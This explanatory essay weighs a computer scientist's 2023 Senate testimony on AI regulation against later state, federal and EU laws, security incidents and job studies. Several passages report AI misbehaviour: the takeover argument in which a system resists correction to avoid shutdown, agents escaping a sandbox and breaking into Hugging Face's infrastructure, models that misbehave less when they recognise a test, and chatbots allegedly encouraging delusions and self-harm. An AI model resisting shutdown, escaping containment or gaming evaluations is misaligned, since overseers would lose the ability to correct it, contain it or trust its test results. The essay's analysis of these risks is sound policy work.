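The states took the main action on regulating private companies. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. The vote left states free to act, but it did not create the protections Venkatasubramanian wanted from Congress.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. He criticised Colorado's law by name in the order, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

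Colorado had passed that law in 2024, and it came closer to his six protections than any federal measure on private companies. Businesses that used AI for important decisions about things like jobs, housing or health care would have had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. They would also have had to notify people, explain unfavourable decisions, offer an appeal and report discrimination to the state's attorney general. But the law would have let them assess their own systems, without the independent testing he had asked for, and it exempted many small employers from some duties.

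The governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations and later supported a ten-year halt to state AI regulation. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. Colorado replaced the law the following month. EPIC, a privacy group that supports such state laws, writes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

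The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must still tell people when automated technology has been used in an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, people can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC notes that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Colorado thus kept notice and some human recourse but dropped the duties to look for problems in advance. The 2025 federal guidance did nearly the opposite. Venkatasubramanian had asked for both notice and testing because notice lets a person challenge one decision, while testing can reveal an error that affects thousands who never complain. Colorado's legislature postponed the original duties and then replaced them before they took effect, so they provide no evidence on whether such rules reduce discrimination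 or whether the costs are as high as opponents feared.

### Europe's delay and the bills in Congress

The European Union has passed a binding law for both companies and governments. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and include risk management, documentation and human oversight. But the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. Europe is still ahead of Congress on the rules he wanted, but most of its protections for people facing automated decisions don't yet apply.

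Peters's committee kept working on government use of AI. Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that the need for transparency and accountability was acknowledged at the Senate's two AI hearings on 16 May, one of them held by his committee. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement* (2023), prepared for the November hearing, he warned of risks to civil liberties and "even our human agency".

Peters also introduced the Transparent Automated Governance Act of 2023, which would have made agencies tell people when automated systems were used in important decisions about them and let them appeal to a human. His PREPARED for AI Act of 2024 would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying or using it. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved both bills, but neither became law. Rand Paul now chairs the committee, and Peters is its senior Democrat.

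Congress has not passed the general law on automated decisions in the private sector that Venkatasubramanian asked for. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Givens recommended at the hearing as a possible model, would require companies to assess automated systems used in important decisions and report to the FTC. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, is even closer to what he asked for, since it would require independent evaluations before and after a system goes into use.

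Newer bills focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In September 2025 Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Venkatasubramanian, and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley proposed that developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme before release. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. In November 2026 Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, but not systems such as a bank's loan formula or an agency's fraud detector.

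## His forecasts about more powerful AI and about jobs

At the end of the hearing, Peters asked each witness what risks artificial general intelligence (AGI) posed and how likely it was in the near future. He said Congress usually waits for a technology to cause trouble before regulating it, and he feared that AI was moving too fast for that.

Givens declined to make a prediction. She said advanced systems would raise many of the problems people already faced, "but simply supercharged", and that agencies had to learn to deal with present harms before they could start on future ones.

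Venkatasubramanian agreed with her. "AGI does not keep me up at night," he said. He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, and thought the problem would be the same if an AGI made the error. He bet that the harms from more powerful systems would be "no different from the harms we are seeing right now". He also expected rules written for today's harms to adjust as the technology improved.

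Matheny said he did not know whether AGI was near. He named steps that would help either way, including standards backed by outside tests or audits, better knowledge among policymakers, and controls on where large amounts of computing power go.

Venkatasubramanian never said how soon AGI might arrive. The date hardly matters if stronger systems cause the same harms as existing ones and the same rules can control them. His answer depends on both forecasts, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. He also wrote that AI was not about to bring about humanity's downfall, a narrower claim about the near future that has been correct so far.

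### Matheny's warnings about security

Matheny (2023) spent most of *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* on dangers that Venkatasubramanian barely mentioned. He warned that the country was unprepared for AI that helps people create new cyber weapons, spread disinformation on a large scale or design advanced biological weapons. He said governments would struggle because private companies drive the technology and employ most of the people who can assess it, and because it advances faster than policy. Another reason he gave was that intelligence agencies have no reliable way to tell harmless use from malicious use, or an accident from an attack.

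He explained the cyber threat in answer to Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Language models can write both software and English, so many people with less skill might become able to mount attacks that only governments could mount in 2023. Defenders can use the same tools, for example to notice an intrusion as it happens instead of weeks later. He did not know which side would gain more. When Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked Venkatasubramanian about AI in cyber defence, he passed the question to Matheny as the better qualified witness.

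Matheny cited AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Tools like it could speed up medical research, but he feared that similar ones could help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature.

He recommended eight actions:

1. Homeland Security's cyber strategies, and the teams that test its defences by attacking them, should keep track of advances in AI.
2. The United States and its allies should push for international AI standards that put privacy, security and safety first.
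3. The government should consider a regulatory framework based on AI's risks and benefits for security, civil liberties and competitiveness.
4. It should treat the powerful computers used for AI as critical infrastructure, and consider tracking where they go and what people use them for.
5. Intelligence agencies should collect much more information on AI developers in hostile states, and governments, researchers and industry should share more of what they know.
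6. Agencies should bring in outside experts through short-term and part-time posts and security clearances.
7. Federal contracts should require safeguards against accidents and attacks, along with techniques such as watermarking, which marks AI-generated text or images so that others can detect them.
8. The country should spend more on defences against biological threats.

Venkatasubramanian would have supported the third and seventh of these, at least in outline. But Matheny was worried about a different kind of failure. Unlike a fraud detector that hurts people by giving wrong answers, a model that helps someone write a computer virus does harm by giving right ones, so a test of accuracy would count it as a success.

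### The extinction statement and a reply to it

Public debate about AI soon shifted to the dangers of more powerful systems. Later in March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones. On 30 May, another group said in a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning.

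The sentence contained no argument. The usual argument begins with developers building a system that is better than people at most work, including planning and writing software. Its training leaves it with a goal that differs from the developers'. Most goals are easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it succeeds, people may never regain control. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes this as a scenario with "radically different governance problems", in which the danger of extinction or subjugation far outweighs every other issue.

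Critics can dispute each step, but the last one bears directly on the core of Venkatasubramanian's position, because monitoring, reporting and human recourse all depend on people being able to find a failure and then correct it.

Nobody has a good way to calculate the odds. Hinton has put them at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who also signed, told the magazine that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, argued in New Delhi in February 2026 that competition makes the danger worse. According to Fortune (2026), he believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm, but that if one company stopped alone, rivals would overtake it and its investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, voluntary promises will not be enough. Venkatasubramanian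 told Congress the same about ordinary AI.

Some critics thought the statement served its signatories' interests. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused them of using a frightening threat to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave a fuller reply in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* Arvind Narayanan was the researcher Venkatasubramanian had quoted on "snake oil". The three argued that a malicious person using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also warned that rules designed around rogue AI could entrench the companies asking for them. Their main point was that harms already under way should come first. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they argued, the companies among them should shut down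 their data centres. Since the companies had not done so, they presumably thought the danger was some way off.

This position is close to Venkatasubramanian's but less dismissive. Lazar and colleagues accepted that recent advances might have made a rogue AI more likely and wanted precautions against risks that had not yet appeared. Their point about malicious people supports Matheny at least as much as it supports Venkatasubramanian.

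The argument from urgency has held up less well. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. Others said training should stop, which is roughly what Lazar and colleagues had said a sincere believer would conclude. It is no longer safe to assume that the people building these systems regard loss of control as a distant problem, although the insiders' fear does not prove that extinction is close.

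### Whether stronger systems cause the same harms

The lawsuits against OpenAI offer one test of Venkatasubramanian's first forecast. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company that month, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

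If the allegations are true, a company put a product into wide use without making sure it was safe, and vulnerable people were harmed. That partly fits what he told Blumenthal, that companies often fail to ask what effect their algorithms have. But the harm happens in a new way, since a loan formula can refuse a person credit but can't talk that person further into a delusion.

Cyber misuse fits Matheny's forecast much better than his. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal who seemed unable to write working malware alone had used its model Claude to develop and sell ransomware. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Matheny had described in outline both the lower skill attackers would need and the larger scale of attacks.

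There is less evidence on biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This precaution does not show that anyone had used a model this way.

The hardest cases for Venkatasubramanian are those in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems, and then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The biased hospital program, by contrast, did what its makers had built it to do.

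He could correctly reply that a break-in is an old harm, whoever commits it, but with a definition that broad, almost nothing could count against his forecast. It is more useful for a legislator to ask whether the precautions that prevent one harm also prevent the other.

### Whether his rules would reach frontier models

Four of Venkatasubramanian's six protections make sense for a frontier model: independent testing, clear responsibility, stated harms and reporting. The other two, notice and human alternatives, make less sense when a model is not yet making decisions about anyone. An essay in Time also recommends independent audits of AI laboratories. It notes that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and argues that they could also catch systems that escape human control or copy themselves. It calls for safety standards before and after deployment, much as Venkatasubramanian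 did.

Advanced models are also harder to test than a loan formula, which gives the same applicant the same score whether or not an auditor is watching. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that advanced models sometimes recognise a test and misbehave less when they do. A good test result may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

The larger gap is that the rules might not apply until a model is deployed. In his written statement, Venkatasubramanian asked for oversight of "any AI deployments that impact people", and in his oral testimony he spoke of systems with a meaningful effect on rights, opportunities or critical services. He did ask for tests before deployment, but a company that never plans to deploy a model could argue that it doesn't have to run them. Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models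 for internal use only. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe.

The European Union has already run into a version of this problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving AI systems probably would not cover the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, the public record shows no sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights, and "property" in the act seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has recognised the mismatch in its guidelines for the separate rules on AI models. But the case shows that a reporting law can fail to cover an incident that experts consider serious because its drafters had other harms in mind.

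Congress could fix this by basing the duties on a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. Matheny's proposal to track AI hardware would help, since a company needs the hardware long before it releases anything. But that would still be a new rule, and Venkatasubramanian had said he was not worried about existing rules failing to keep up with new technology.

Google favours two separate systems for governing AI. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss its proposal for an industry-based body, supervised by a federal agency, to govern frontier AI. Existing laws would apply to widely used, less capable systems. Kent Walker is Google's president of global affairs, so he has an obvious interest in how much power industry gets. The division is still sensible, because a bank's loan formula and a model that can break into computers need different tests and different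 inspectors.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that early rules adapt well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours he said that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices restrict later ones. He takes misuse seriously and thinks a model turning on humanity is unlikely, though not impossible. Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His warning about path dependency is reasonable, but American experience so far suggests otherwise. Colorado replaced its law before the law took effect, and a new administration rewrote the federal guidance within 13 months.

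### "Overpromising" and jobs

Hassan also asked what the government should do about AI in the workplace. Venkatasubramanian first recommended training that would reach people who did not already have access to it. He then said he "fundamentally" believed that AI displaces workers because of "overpromising". In his view, employers replace people with systems that turn out to cause more problems than they solve, because nobody supervises the systems properly. With good governance, he said, "we will need more jobs for workers".

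Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for that work again, after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

But supervising AI creates more jobs than AI removes only under certain conditions. Suppose 100 caseworkers handle 1,000 benefit claims a day. The agency buys software that drafts every decision, and a person checks each draft. If checking a draft takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand, the agency needs 25 checkers. With five more people to test and monitor the software, 30 jobs remain. The number of claims would have to rise almost fourfold to bring back the other 70. If checking takes as long as the original work, the agency needs 105 people, but then it has no reason to buy the software. His forecast is therefore most plausible for AI that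 saves little labour, unless cheaper services create much new demand.

AI now saves a lot of labour, at least in software. In 2024, the Brown Daily Herald's *Computer science, economics experts discuss AI influence on job market* quoted Venkatasubramanian's Brown colleague Shriram Krishnamurthi, who said AI tools could barely do advanced undergraduate courses and asked how they would "build serious, large-scale systems". In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described converting about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. One engineer supervised Claude, so the project had the human supervision that Venkatasubramanian wanted.

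Some people still overpromise what AI can do. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. An employer who reduced staff in line with the first figure would cut too many jobs.

The employment figures are mixed. A Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in August 2026 found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the study's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no visible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted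 that young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

Researchers disagree partly because they use different data. According to a Brookings review, a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. They used a public household survey, which has a much smaller sample than the private payroll records used in some other research. Such a survey is hard to divide by both age and exposure, so it could miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties. Iscenko and Millet, by contrast, found in 2026 that job advertisements had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so something else probably started the fall.

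Together, these studies don't support a forecast of mass unemployment, and Venkatasubramanian was right to resist one. They do suggest that AI may be making some careers harder to enter, which "overpromising" does not explain well. Employers who had simply been fooled would probably start hiring again once the systems disappointed them. Nobody can fully test his claim that governance would create jobs, because Congress never put that governance into law.

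Givens gave Hassan a different answer, about the quality of work. She described warehouses where software dictates workers' every movement in the name of efficiency, which can leave people worse off even if they keep their jobs. *A people-first vision for the future of work* (Friedler, Booth and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same concern. Sorelle Friedler, who had worked with Venkatasubramanian on the mathematics of police patrols, argues with her co-authors that work has been getting worse as employers underpay and overwork people, and that an AI future which supports workers is possible. Their claim is more cautious than Venkatasubramanian's because they do not predict that such a future will come.

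### What he has said since

Venkatasubramanian has largely kept to these views. In February 2024 he told The Brown Daily Herald that technology companies were probably in "a hype wave", laying people off in some areas to hire more in AI. He expected new fields that no one could have imagined five years earlier. He said students were entering "a maelstrom of chaos", but he thought things would start to settle "within a couple of years". By late 2026 they had not settled for young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI. In the same article, Krishnamurthi said that entry-level jobs were the most vulnerable, and the evidence since then fits his forecast better than Venkatasubramanian's.

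Later that year Brown Alumni Magazine (2024) quoted Venkatasubramanian as saying that AI's "progress and direction are not inevitable". This view may best explain his lack of interest in AGI. He thinks talk of an unstoppable technology encourages people to give up choices they can still make.

He returned to both subjects in a video interview in July 2025. Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI’s opportunities, threats* (2025) reports that he considered many fears about AI overblown, including the fear that it would take over the planet. "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us," he said. He compared AI to a calculator, which he called "a device that was smarter than you", according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin professor at Brown explains why AI won’t replace creative work*. He said people had always adopted such tools, handed over the boring work and moved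 on to something more creative.

One weakness of the comparison is that a calculator does one narrow task and waits for the next instruction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a series of actions nobody had asked for, which a system can do without being alive or conscious.

On jobs, he said that AI gave "B-minus / C-plus answers" and was unlikely to replace anyone whose work needed creativity, thinking or experience. He was describing only "systems in existence today", so later models don't disprove his claim. But the grade soon went out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026).

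He also presents an undated video series with Michael Littman, Brown's associate provost for AI. The series page, Brown University's *AI*, is subtitled "It's Not As Bad As You Think! (But it's Pretty Bad)" and lists episodes called "Replacing Workers" and "Exterminating Humanity" as coming soon. According to its blurb, the second will separate Hollywood fantasy from "the existential risks we should actually be concerned about". This promotional text may not be his wording, but it allows for more danger than he admitted to the senators.
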